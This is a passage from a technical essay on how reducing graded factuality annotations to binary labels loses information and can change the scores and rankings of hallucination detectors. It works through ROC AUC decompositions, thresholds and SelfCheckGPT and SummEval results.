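However, a split can raise a correlation by chance, which may be why people sometimes think it removes noise. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of several settings. The split produced a higher correlation in 41% of samples when the true correlation was 0.10 and there were 50 cases, but in only 0.6% when the true correlation was 0.50 and there were 200 cases. It is therefore poor evidence for binarising if a weak detector does better against binary labels than against grades on a small test set.

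F1 and balanced accuracy add a second loss, because they also reduce the detector's scores to two classes. Cohen assumed that splitting both variables at the mean would apply the 0.80 factor twice. MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is wrong, and that the correct result is

$$r_{\text{both binary}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

Squaring the factor gives nearly the same answer as the correct formula when the correlation is weak. For a detector with a correlation of 0.80, squaring the factor gives 0.51 and the correct formula gives 0.59, which is still a large drop from 0.80.

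Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials, two thirds of which had a binary outcome. Those trials had more participants on average, yet larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. They conclude that researchers compensate for uninformative outcomes by recruiting more people, but not enough. The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the comparison is loose because some of the outcomes were binary by nature and the two groups of trials probably differ in other ways.

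### Do factuality grades look like a normal curve?

The formula compares a binary label with a continuous scale, but factuality annotators usually choose from three to five grades. Those grades lose some detail before anyone converts them to binary labels, so the cut causes only part of the total loss.

The normal model itself can show how much. Suppose that annotators sort a normal quantity into grades, with boundaries $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_k$ running from minus infinity to infinity, and that an analyst scores each grade by the average of $X$ within it. The equivalent share of the sample that the grades keep is

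$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\left(\phi(a_{i-1})-\phi(a_i)\right)^2}{p_i}$$

With two grades, this reduces to the square of the factor above. With the three SelfCheckGPT grades, it is 79%, and the strict cut lowers it to 55%. The three-level scale therefore accounts for 21 of the 45 percentage points lost, and the cut accounts for the other 24.

The loss can also be calculated from the actual grades, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, without assuming a normal distribution. If a detector's average score rises in equal steps along that scale, binarising multiplies its correlation with the grades by the correlation between the grades and the binary labels. That second correlation is 0.85 for the strict cut and 0.88 for the lenient one, equivalent to losing 28% and 23% of the sentences. These are better estimates of the loss for this dataset than the 45% and 38% from the continuous model.

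Iannario and colleagues find the same pattern with a different model, in which a hidden continuous variable determines the grade and depends on one or more predictors. In their simplest model with a logistic error, making the scale binary multiplies the variance of the estimated effects by 1.65 for a four-level scale, 1.97 for six levels, 2.18 for ten and 2.28 for twenty. The increase for four levels is therefore already just over half the increase for twenty. The factor is much larger in some of their other models, reaching 5.16 for four levels when two predictors interact.

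Factuality grades also bunch together. *HypoEval* (2025), which tests a method for grading text automatically, describes SummEval's consistency scores as "highly skewed towards 5". The experts gave straight 5s to 81.6% of the summaries, so their grades record no differences in accuracy among those summaries for the strict cut to erase. The table above still shows a loss of more than half the sample for SummEval under that cut, because the normal model assumes that these summaries differ in accuracy and that the cut erases the differences.

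Suppose the underlying accuracy is normally distributed and the annotators had graded the other 18.4% of summaries on an infinitely fine scale. The grades would still retain only as much information as 51% of the sample, because so many summaries share the top grade. The strict cut retains 47%. Almost all of the loss comes from the scale, and the cut removes at most about 8% of what remains. For the 90.6% version, the cut removes less than 5%.

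That estimate depends on how far apart the low grades are. If the four lower grades are equally common and a detector's average score changes by the same amount at each step from 5 down to 1, the strict cut removes about 20% of the information. The normal model gives a smaller figure because it assumes less variation among the texts in the bottom fifth. Which assumption fits better depends on whether a summary graded 1 is much less accurate than one graded 4, and we can't tell that from SummEval's grades alone.

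It's also unclear whether the many summaries scored 5 differ in factuality. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues asked their annotators to consider whether a summary reproduces the facts accurately and makes up nothing untrue. A summary can't do better than that, so two summaries with 5s may be equal, or one might contain a misleading phrase that the annotators forgave. The loss implied by the normal model is real only in the second case, where it happened during annotation.

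Cohen expected the normal model to overstate the loss somewhat for real data, and suggested that the true factors might be 1% to 15% higher. For a cut at the median, that would mean a factor between 0.81 and 0.92. Cohen was describing psychological scales, and a scale with four fifths of its items at one end departs further from the normal model.

The model also assumes that groups differ only in their averages. Mathias, a commenter on Erik's post, gives a counterexample with two normally distributed groups, both with mean 0 but with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A cut at −0.5 puts 31% of the first group and 40% of the second below it. Two generators could likewise have the same average accuracy but different shares of acceptable texts, because one produces more very good and very bad texts. Erik replies that whether to call such a difference spurious is partly a matter of opinion. For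 factuality, it could be exactly what a user wants to know, but the full grades would also show it, and would show that it came from the spread.

### When the loss is small

The cut removes little information when few texts lie near it. If 100 texts are graded on a five-point scale and the cut falls between 3 and 4, the factor is again the correlation between the grade and the binary label, assuming that a detector's average score rises by the same amount with each grade.

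| Texts at grades 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Correlation of grade with binary label | Equivalent loss of sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 45, 4, 2, 4, 45 | 0.98 | 4% |

In the second row, the grades have two peaks, and the binary label mostly records which peak a grade is near. Entropy still falls by a third, from 1.52 bits to 1.00, because it counts the difference between a 5 and a 4 as much as the difference between a 5 and a 1. The 4% figure is more useful for comparing detectors.

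Merging rare grades loses little information for a similar reason. Iannario and colleagues merge the two grades at each end of a scale. The variance rises by 22% when a five-level scale with 5.1% of responses at each extreme shrinks to three levels, but by only 1.5% when a ten-level scale with 1.7% at each extreme shrinks to eight. Merging a severity class that annotators almost never use with its neighbour therefore does little harm to an overall comparison. The merge would still matter to someone studying that class, such as the few summaries that accuse a real person of a crime.

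Sometimes the two classes are real. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, criticises sorting patients into responders and non-responders to a treatment, but accepts that some divisions are natural, such as "cured" and "not cured" after an infection. MacCallum and colleagues allow the same exception, but only if researchers use suitable statistical methods to show that two groups exist and find the point that separates them, which a median split would almost certainly miss.

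Their other exception is a variable with many values at one extreme. When a survey asks how many cigarettes people smoke a day, for example, many answer zero, so "smoker" is a meaningful class even though it hides the difference between one cigarette and forty. SummEval's 5s resemble those zeros. SelfCheckGPT has a cluster at the other extreme, with 32 of its 238 passages consisting entirely of major inaccuracies. Separating those passages from the rest would mark a difference in kind, but it would also treat a passage with one small error the same as one that is wrong in most of its sentences.

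The loss can also be small because the distinction that the cut removes was mostly noise. Suppose that annotators can tell an accurate sentence from a flawed one, but choose between "minor" and "major" by tossing a coin. The grade then reveals nothing about the sentence beyond what the strict label reveals, and

$$I(T;B) = I(T;G)$$

The strict cut still removes 0.725 bits per label, but all of them record the results of coin tosses. A lenient cut on the same grades would be much worse, because it would keep those results and group half of the flawed sentences with the accurate ones.

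General unreliability in the grades doesn't justify a cut, though people often defend binarising on the grounds that annotators can tell high from low but can't be trusted with fine grades. MacCallum and colleagues tested this by simulating measurements with random error of the same size everywhere on the scale. A median split lowered reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences, from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value. The split doesn't remove the error, because texts close to the cut can still land on either side by chance, and it then counts them as wholly different from similar texts on the other side.

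Researchers can find out which case applies by having two people grade the same texts independently and looking only at the texts both consider flawed. Merging "minor" and "major" loses very little information if one person's choice between them doesn't help predict the other's, but it loses real information if it does. Manakul and colleagues report that their annotators agreed more with the two grades merged, but this doesn't show which case applies, because merging removes every disagreement about severity, whether the grades were noisy or merely hard to assign.

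## Why do a detector's scores change when the cut moves?

In the table of eight invented summaries, moving the cut from lenient to strict lowered the detector's F1 and ROC AUC, although its score for each summary stayed the same. The share of summaries labelled acceptable fell, which affects F1 and average precision even when a detector separates the classes equally well. Texts D and E also switched class, which changed the groups the detector had to separate and can affect every measure that uses the binary labels.

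### The effect of the share acceptable

Let $u$ be the share of texts that are unacceptable, $r$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ur}{u(1+r) + (1-u)f}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}$$

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for F1. The formula for balanced accuracy doesn't contain $u$. The table shows the effect on a detector that flags 80% of unacceptable texts and 20% of acceptable ones, using the shares from published versions of two datasets.

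| Labels | Share unacceptable | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F1 if every text is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, *TRUE* | 18.4% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| SummEval, Laban and colleagues | 9.4% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Polytope, Laban and colleagues | 93.4% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Polytope, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues | 12.8% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

In the third row, flagging every summary scores higher than using the useful detector. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a detector gives every text the same score, flagging them all gives the highest expected F1. That F1 is close to 0 when unacceptable texts are rare and close to 1 when they are common. Accuracy also depends heavily on the share of texts in each class, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

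Average precision has the same problem because its chance level is the share of unacceptable texts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two datasets in which each class has the same score distribution in both. Average precision is 0.918 when half the items are positive and 0.463 when 5% are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) repeats every negative item 99 times and finds that average precision changes but the ROC curve does not.

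The SelfCheckGPT results show how hard it is to compare scores across two cuts. The best detector that Manakul and colleagues tested, which asks ChatGPT whether other sampled answers support a sentence, scored 93.42 out of 100 when any inaccuracy counted and 53.19 when only major ones did. Random guessing would score 72.96 and 29.72. The detector's lead over chance grew slightly, from 20 points to 23, but fell from 76% to 33% of the largest possible lead. Neither calculation isolates the effect of the cut, because the second test also left out 276 sentences from passages that were invented throughout, and those may have been the easiest to detect.

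Reweighting the two classes to equal size would remove the effect of the share of texts labelled acceptable from F1 and average precision. Both would still depend on the cut, because moving it also changes which texts are in each class. ROC AUC depends on the cut for the same reason. It is unaffected by class balance only while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

### ROC AUC as an average over pairs of levels

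*Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations* (Wang and Chang, 2011) treats ROC AUC as a function of the cut. Its example is diabetes, which doctors diagnose from a continuous blood measurement. If health authorities revise the cut, the apparent performance of every other test for diabetes may change.

For graded labels, the function has a simple form. Let $n_g$ be the number of texts at grade $g$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the level-pair AUC between a worse grade $i$ and a better grade $j$. If grades up to $c$ are unacceptable, then

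$$\text{ROC AUC}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \le c < j} n_i\, n_j\, A_{ij}}{\sum_{i \le c < j} n_i\, n_j}$$

ROC AUC is a weighted average of the level-pair AUCs for all pairs of levels that the cut separates. Each pair's weight is the number of texts at one level multiplied by the number at the other.

We can prove this by counting pairs. ROC AUC is the number of points the detector earns for ranking pairs of one unacceptable and one acceptable text, divided by the number of pairs. Each pair belongs to exactly one combination of grades $i$ and $j$. That combination contains $n_i n_j$ pairs, so by the definition of $A_{ij}$ the detector earns $n_i n_j A_{ij}$ points on it. The numerator is the sum of these points over all combinations that the cut separates, and the denominator is the total number of pairs in those combinations.

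This explains the drop from 0.90 to 0.80 in the eight invented summaries.

| Grades compared | Pairs | Points | Counted under lenient cut? | Counted under strict cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 4 against 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 5.5 | yes | no |
| 5 against 4 | 6 | 4 | no | yes |

Each cut uses 15 pairs, and nine are in both sets. The strict cut replaces six pairs on which the detector scored 5.5 points with six on which it scored 4, so the total falls from 13.5 to 12.

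Fairness research uses the same decomposition, with groups of people in place of grades. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that the overall AUC of a risk score is a weighted combination of the AUCs for pairs of groups. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes the weights as counts of pairs. The component AUCs can differ a lot. In data on violent reoffending, Kallus and Zhou's model had AUCs of 0.74 among black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, but 0.60 and 0.81 for the two comparisons across groups.

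The identity also applies to balanced accuracy at a fixed detector threshold, because balanced accuracy equals the ROC AUC of the detector's yes-or-no flags. Moving the cut therefore changes balanced accuracy in the same way, by changing which grades are compared and how much each comparison counts.

### One detector on a three-level scale

With three grades (accurate, minor and major), there are three level pairs, and each cut uses two of them:

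$$\text{strict} = \frac{n_{\text{min}}\,A_{\text{min,acc}} + n_{\text{maj}}\,A_{\text{maj,acc}}}{n_{\text{min}} + n_{\text{maj}}}$$

$$\text{lenient} = \frac{n_{\text{acc}}\,A_{\text{maj,acc}} + n_{\text{min}}\,A_{\text{maj,min}}}{n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{min}}}$$

The number of accurate texts cancels out of the strict formula because those texts make up the whole acceptable class. Similarly, the number of texts with major errors cancels out of the lenient formula because they make up the whole unacceptable class.

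Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed at each grade, with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 for accurate texts, 1 for texts with minor errors and 2 for texts with major errors. Its level-pair AUC is 0.76 for either pair of neighbouring grades and 0.92 for accurate texts against those with major errors. The table gives its ROC AUC on four datasets that differ only in how many texts have each grade.

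| Accurate | Minor | Major | Strict cut | Lenient cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 150 | 800 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 516 | 631 | 761 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With equal numbers of texts at each grade, both cuts give 0.76 and 0.92 equal weight, so the detector gets the same score under each. In the second row, most of the texts that the strict cut labels unacceptable have only minor errors, which makes them hard to tell from accurate texts. Under the lenient cut, most comparisons are between accurate texts and texts with major errors, which are easy to tell apart. The third row reverses the numbers of accurate texts and texts with major errors, which swaps the scores for the two cuts. The last row uses the grade counts from SelfCheckGPT, and the detector scores slightly worse under the lenient cut.

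It's natural to expect a lenient cut to raise the score, since serious errors should be easier to detect. But a lenient cut also puts minor errors in the acceptable class, so the detector has to rank major errors above them. If the accurate-against-major pair is the easiest of the three, the lenient cut gives the higher ROC AUC only when

$$\frac{A_{\text{maj,acc}} - A_{\text{maj,min}}}{n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{min}}} < \frac{A_{\text{maj,acc}} - A_{\text{min,acc}}}{n_{\text{min}} + n_{\text{maj}}}$$

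A lenient cut can therefore lower a detector's ROC AUC even when the grades are equally common. For example, a detector might flag any name or number missing from the source, and score one wrong date almost as high as an invented career. Its level-pair AUCs could be 0.85 for accurate against minor, 0.60 for minor against major and 0.90 for accurate against major. With equal numbers at each grade, its ROC AUC would be 0.88 under the strict cut and 0.75 under the lenient one.

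The second row of the table probably resembles the output of a good generator, and the third row that of a poor one. A detector's ROC AUC can thus change from one generator to the next even when its ability to tell any two grades apart stays the same. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found in 2022 that balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles was about 10 points lower for newer generators than for the oldest ones. They attribute the difference to obvious errors in the older summaries, such as repetition. That would mean a larger share of the unacceptable summaries from newer generators had errors close to the cut. However, their binary labels don't record severity, so we can't use them to check this explanation.

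### When the threshold doesn't follow the cut

Balanced accuracy and F1 also depend on the decision threshold, and the best threshold for one cut is usually not the best for another. In the eight summaries, balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.55 fell from 0.73 to 0.53 when the cut changed from lenient to strict. With the best threshold for each cut, it is 0.83 both times, so the whole drop came from keeping the threshold fixed. Using the lenient cut's best threshold for both cuts would lower balanced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.70.

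The size of this loss depends on how well the detector separates the grades. The next table uses the three-level detector again, with equal numbers of texts at each grade, and varies the distance between the average scores of neighbouring grades. By symmetry, the figures are the same for both cuts.

| Distance between neighbouring grades | Balanced accuracy with the right threshold | With the other cut's threshold |
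|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| no overlap | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A weak detector loses less than 2 points because its scores for different grades overlap so much that no threshold separates them well. A perfect detector loses 25 points if its threshold lies between accurate and minor, because it then flags every minor error, and minor errors make up half of the acceptable class under the lenient cut.

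Detectors that output probabilities also have this problem. A sentence might have a 70% chance of containing some inaccuracy and a 20% chance of containing a major one. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector trained on strict labels would flag the sentence, but one trained on lenient labels would not. Even when the probability refers to the right cut, 0.5 may not be the right threshold. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* shows that, for accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is never above 0.5 and is often lower.

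### How benchmarks set the threshold

| Method | Example | Needs labels from the test dataset? | If the cut moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned per dataset for balanced accuracy | Laban and colleagues | yes | the threshold moves too |
| tuned on the geometric mean of the two success rates | *TRUE* | yes | the threshold moves too |
| one tuned threshold per detector | Tang and colleagues, second setting | yes, but pooled | one compromise for all datasets |
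| fixed at the midpoint of the detector's scale | *MiniCheck* (2024) | no | the threshold stays |

Laban and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each dataset using its validation half. Because the datasets have different conversion rules, this in effect adapts the detector to each rule before the test. The resulting scores give a fair picture of what a detector can do with labelled examples, but are a weaker guide to how it would perform for a user who has none.

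*TRUE* uses ROC AUC as its main measure, but for datasets with a development set it also tunes a threshold to maximise

$$\sqrt{r\,(1-f)}$$

This is the geometric mean of the two success rates, whereas balanced accuracy is their ordinary average. The geometric mean penalises uneven results more. For example, a threshold with success rates of 0.95 and 0.55 has a higher balanced accuracy than one with 0.74 on both (0.75 against 0.74), but a lower geometric mean (0.72 against 0.74). *TRUE* then reports plain accuracy at the chosen threshold. Unlike the geometric mean, plain accuracy depends on the share of examples in each class.

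Tang and colleagues tested detectors with separate thresholds and with a single one. The detectors give higher scores to more consistent summaries, and for every detector the average best threshold was higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. XSum summaries reword their articles more, so even accurate ones get low scores. A single threshold is therefore a compromise between the two datasets, though it didn't always do worse. On CNN/DailyMail summaries from the newest generators, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3 to 61.0 with a single threshold, while QuestEval rose from 63.7 to 70.2, which reversed their order even though the labels were the same. Small validation sets may have produced poor separate thresholds. The separate-threshold figures also average over several datasets, so the two settings may not be strictly comparable.

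Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, argue that tuning on the dataset under test is unrealistic because users often lack labelled data. They tested five detectors on summaries from recent generators and found that the best thresholds varied widely between datasets. Balanced accuracy was substantially lower with thresholds tuned on other datasets, or set at the midpoint, than with thresholds tuned on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflates accuracy, however, because it also fits that set's random quirks. In most of these datasets, a single unfaithful statement makes a summary unacceptable, so thresholds can evidently fail to transfer even when the labelling rule is much the same.

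Other results suggest that the choice of threshold usually matters less. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) moved thresholds between two datasets and found a loss of at most 0.028 for detectors that score individual claims. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for checking citations, compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the one that gave the best F1. F1 differed by less than 0.35 points for seven of the eight tools and by 8.22 points for the eighth, whose higher F1 came with a false-positive rate of 34%. *MiniCheck* justifies its fixed midpoint partly by arguing that most detectors give scores near the ends of their range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

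None of these tests moved the label cut. When a detector's scores are near the extremes, the choice of threshold matters little, but the choice of cut can matter more. If a detector gives nearly every minor error a score of 0.98, it classes them with the serious errors at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, so its balanced accuracy will suffer under a lenient cut.

### A token-level test that moved both

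Min and colleagues tested small changes to the label cut. Their detector, TokenHD, scores each token (a word or part of a word) in a model's solution to a problem. They set both the label cut and the decision threshold to 0.5, then changed one at a time to 0.45 or 0.55 and recorded F1 on solutions that contained errors.

| Benchmark | F1 at the default | Lowest and highest F1 | Largest change from default |
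|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 60.73 | 59.65 to 61.26 | 1.08 |
| Olym-Math | 65.42 | 64.78 to 65.42 | 0.64 |
| GPQA (science) | 63.47 | 61.81 to 64.63 | 1.66 |
| Olym-Phy (physics) | 63.68 | 63.51 to 64.46 | 0.78 |
| FinQA (finance) | 61.34 | 57.97 to 63.47 | 3.37 |

The paper concludes that its evaluation isn't sensitive to the exact thresholds. This is evidence against the idea that any movement of a cut substantially changes the results, but it's narrow. The table combines the four changes, so it doesn't separate the effect of the label cut from that of the decision threshold. The test also covers only the 8-billion-parameter version of the detector. That version's default scores here are 2.0 to 3.8 points below its scores on the same benchmarks elsewhere in the paper, a larger difference than most of the changes the test measures.

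The labels also matter because they measure agreement between two language models, not the severity of an error. GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors, and each token's label is the average of their verdicts. Human raters, with help from another model, scored the quality of a sample of these annotations at 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science, so the annotations may well be good.

A token counts as an error when the average of the two models' verdicts is above the cut. If each model gave one yes-or-no verdict per token, that average could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Raising the cut from 0.5 to 0.55 would then change no labels, but lowering it to 0.45 would make one model's objection enough to label a token an error, whereas the default requires both. Min and colleagues average several passes by each model when they make their training labels. If they did the same here, the possible averages would be closer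 together, and a change of 0.05 might change the labels of a few tokens or none.

A small change in F1 can mean that the detector is robust to the choice of cut, or only that few labels changed. Counting the tokens that switched class would help distinguish the two. Human grades rarely allow small changes to the cut, because on a three-level or five-level scale it has to move by a whole grade. In the SelfCheckGPT data, that reclassifies a third of the sentences.

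## Can moving the cut change which detector ranks first?

Moving the cut changes every detector's ROC AUC, but the ranking stays the same if every AUC rises or falls by the same amount. Two detectors can swap places only if they differ in which grades they separate well.

### When a reversal can occur

Suppose detector A checks whether a sentence is on topic, so it catches an invented career but usually misses a wrong date. Detector B works like the name-and-number checker in the previous section, so it catches both but scores them almost the same. The test set has equal numbers of accurate texts, texts with minor errors and texts with major errors.

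| | Detector A | Detector B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-pair AUC, accurate against minor | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Level-pair AUC, minor against major | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Level-pair AUC, accurate against major | 0.94 | 0.89 | +0.05 |
| ROC AUC, strict cut | 0.77 | 0.845 | −0.075 |
| ROC AUC, lenient cut | 0.92 | 0.77 | +0.15 |

With equal numbers of texts at each grade, the AUC at the strict cut is the average of the AUCs for the two level pairs that include accurate texts, and the AUC at the lenient cut is the average for the two that include major errors. B clearly leads at the strict cut, and A at the lenient one. These detectors are ordinary, since normally distributed scores with equal spread at each grade would produce all six level-pair AUCs.

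Let $d_{ij}$ be A's level-pair AUC minus B's for a worse grade $i$ and a better grade $j$. Because ROC AUC is a weighted average of level-pair AUCs, and the weights depend only on the number of texts at each grade, A's lead at cut $c$ is

$$\text{lead}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \le c < j} n_i\, n_j\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{i \le c < j} n_i\, n_j}$$

A reversal occurs when this lead has opposite signs at two cuts. On a three-level scale, B wins at the strict cut and A at the lenient one when

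$$n_{\text{min}}\,d_{\text{min,acc}} + n_{\text{maj}}\,d_{\text{maj,acc}} \;<\; 0 \;<\; n_{\text{acc}}\,d_{\text{maj,acc}} + n_{\text{min}}\,d_{\text{maj,min}}$$

The example easily satisfies this condition, since the left side is proportional to −0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15 and the right side to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30.

The ranking also depends on the mix of grades. A overtakes B at the strict cut once texts with major errors outnumber those with minor errors by more than four to one. With 500 major and 100 minor, A scores 0.883 and B scores 0.875, so A leads at both cuts. A weaker generator could therefore change which detector ranks first even if the cut stayed the same.

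If A is at least as good as B on every level pair, every $d_{ij}$ is zero or positive. The weights are never negative, so B can't score higher than A at any cut. A third detector with level-pair AUCs of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97 would beat both A and B in the table, scoring 0.91 at the strict cut and 0.945 at the lenient one. The guarantee also holds for any other mix of grades, as long as the level-pair AUCs stay the same.

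Conversely, if A is worse than B on even one level pair, A will rank below B on a dataset made up almost entirely of texts from those two grades, with the cut between them. Checking every level pair is therefore the right test for a ranking that should hold on other data, but it's stricter than necessary for comparing detectors at two particular cuts on one dataset.

This applies to ROC AUC. A detector that beats another on every pair of levels can still score lower on balanced accuracy or F1 if its decision threshold is badly placed. It can also score lower on average precision, which gives extra weight to the texts with the highest scores.

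Showing a reversal also requires enough data to establish both that B is better at one cut and that A is better at the other. The gap of 0.075 at the strict cut reaches twice its standard error at roughly 90 texts per grade if the two detectors' sampling errors are independent. About half as many texts would be enough if those errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for detectors scoring the same texts. The gap at the lenient cut is twice as large and needs only about 20 texts per grade.

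*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five detectors on the LLM-AggreFact collection, divided into 14 datasets. The two best, a GPT-4-turbo prompt and a smaller model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had similar average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different texts. On five of the datasets, fewer than half of the texts flagged by either detector were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo correctly passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke's two figures were nearly swapped. These differences are large enough that moving the cut could reverse the ranking, though binary labels can't show whether the detectors differ on minor errors, major errors or both.

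### SelfCheckGPT's two tasks

The SelfCheckGPT study comes closest to moving the cut on human grades. Manakul and colleagues scored 13 detectors on finding sentences with any inaccuracy (the strict cut), then on finding sentences with major inaccuracies only.

Eight of the detectors use a language model's probabilities for the words in the sentence. Four get them from GPT-3, which wrote the passages, and four from LLaMA-30B as a substitute. Each detector takes the average or the maximum, over the sentence, of either the words' improbability or the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words). The other five detectors compare the sentence with 20 more passages that GPT-3 wrote on the same subject. The table gives average precision out of 100, with ranks in brackets.

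| Detector | Any inaccuracy | Major only, reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, ChatGPT prompt | 93.42 (1) | 53.19 (1) |
| Samples, entailment model | 92.50 (2) | 45.17 (3) |
| GPT-3, maximum improbability | 87.51 (3) | 35.88 (10) |
| GPT-3, maximum entropy | 85.75 (4) | 32.43 (11) |
| Samples, rarest word | 85.63 (5) | 41.04 (4) |
| Samples, question answering | 84.26 (6) | 40.06 (5) |
| GPT-3, average improbability | 83.21 (7) | 38.89 (7) |
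| Samples, BERTScore similarity | 81.96 (8) | 45.96 (2) |
| LLaMA, maximum entropy | 80.92 (9) | 37.32 (8) |
| LLaMA, average entropy | 80.80 (10) | 39.01 (6) |
| GPT-3, average entropy | 80.73 (11) | 37.09 (9) |
| LLaMA, average improbability | 75.43 (12) | 30.32 (12) |
| LLaMA, maximum improbability | 74.01 (13) | 27.14 (13) |

The ChatGPT prompt ranks first at both cuts. The order below it changes a lot, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.57. Both GPT-3 detectors that use a maximum fall seven places, while BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, rises six.

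A possible explanation is that one improbable word is enough to produce a high maximum, so a sentence with a single wrong date can score as high as one that is entirely invented. The maximum is therefore adequate for finding any inaccuracy but bad for separating major from minor ones. BERTScore compares the whole sentence with its nearest match in each of the other passages. One wrong date barely affects the similarity, whereas an invented sentence may have no close match. If this is right, the maximum would resemble detector B in the invented example, and BERTScore would resemble detector A. This remains a guess because Manakul and colleagues don't report results for individual pairs of levels.

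The swap appears to be larger than sampling error, although the study gives no error bars. Treating average precision as a proportion of the positive sentences (1,392 in the first task and 485 in the second) gives a rough standard error. Maximum improbability leads BERTScore by about four standard errors in the first task and trails it by about three in the second. These multiples are too high because sentences from the same passage aren't independent, but both would stay above two even if the variance were doubled. BERTScore's lead of 0.8 points over the entailment model in the second task is well within sampling error.

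The second task changes the cut and also leaves out the wholly invented passages. If maximum improbability did especially well on those passages, removing them would lower its rank even if the cut stayed the same.

Average precision also causes some reordering on its own. Manakul and colleagues report a version of the first task with accurate sentences as the positive class. With the same grades, cut and sentences, maximum improbability drops from third to sixth, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.77 with the original. Part of the fall from third to tenth may therefore come from how the measure weights the top of the list.

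When Manakul and colleagues averaged the grades over each passage and correlated the averages with the detectors' scores, the two detectors that had swapped places were almost level. The Pearson correlation was 58.18 out of 100 for BERTScore and 57.83 for maximum improbability. A near tie is roughly what one would expect if each detector is better at a different part of the scale, although this comparison uses passages instead of sentences.

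A strict cut can also hide a difference without reversing it. Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the ChatGPT prompt's score for detecting any inaccuracy (93.42 with samples, 93.59 with the article), but it raised the score for detecting major inaccuracies from 53.19 to 65.26, a gain of nearly four rough standard errors. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that the article wasn't worth retrieving.

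The entailment model scored 1.3 points higher with the samples than with the article on the first task, and 3.0 points higher with the article on the second. The order reverses, but neither gap is much larger than one standard error.

### Binary and continuous labels on long summaries

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) makes a broader comparison, of 11 detectors on four datasets of summaries of long documents. Three are small models trained to judge whether a source supports a sentence: InFusE, AlignScore and MiniCheck-FT5. Four use larger language models: prompts to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Bespoke model, and a prompting method called FineSurE. The last four use the document's structure to adjust the sentence scores of MiniCheck or Bespoke, either by reweighting the sentences or by a fuller method called StructScore.

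Zhong and Litman turned annotators' judgements of each sentence or clause into two labels for each summary. The continuous label is the percentage of sentences or clauses that are consistent with the source, and the binary label is "consistent" only if that percentage is 100. They evaluated 11 detectors using ROC AUC and balanced accuracy with the binary labels, and Pearson and Spearman correlation with the continuous ones. They also measured how closely the ranking of detectors by ROC AUC matched the ranking by Pearson correlation. The table also compares the ROC AUC ranking with the ranking by Spearman correlation, calculated from the scores they published for each detector.

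| Dataset | Summaries | ROC AUC ranking against Pearson ranking | ROC AUC ranking against Spearman ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm | 293 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Ramprasad'24 | 200 | −0.18 | 0.94 |
| LongEval | 80 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| UniSumEval | 980 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The rankings nearly agree on two datasets and seem unrelated on the other two. Zhong and Litman conclude that continuous labels give a fuller evaluation than binary ones, provided the dataset isn't too skewed. But their comparison changes the measure as well as the label, and the last column shows how much that matters.

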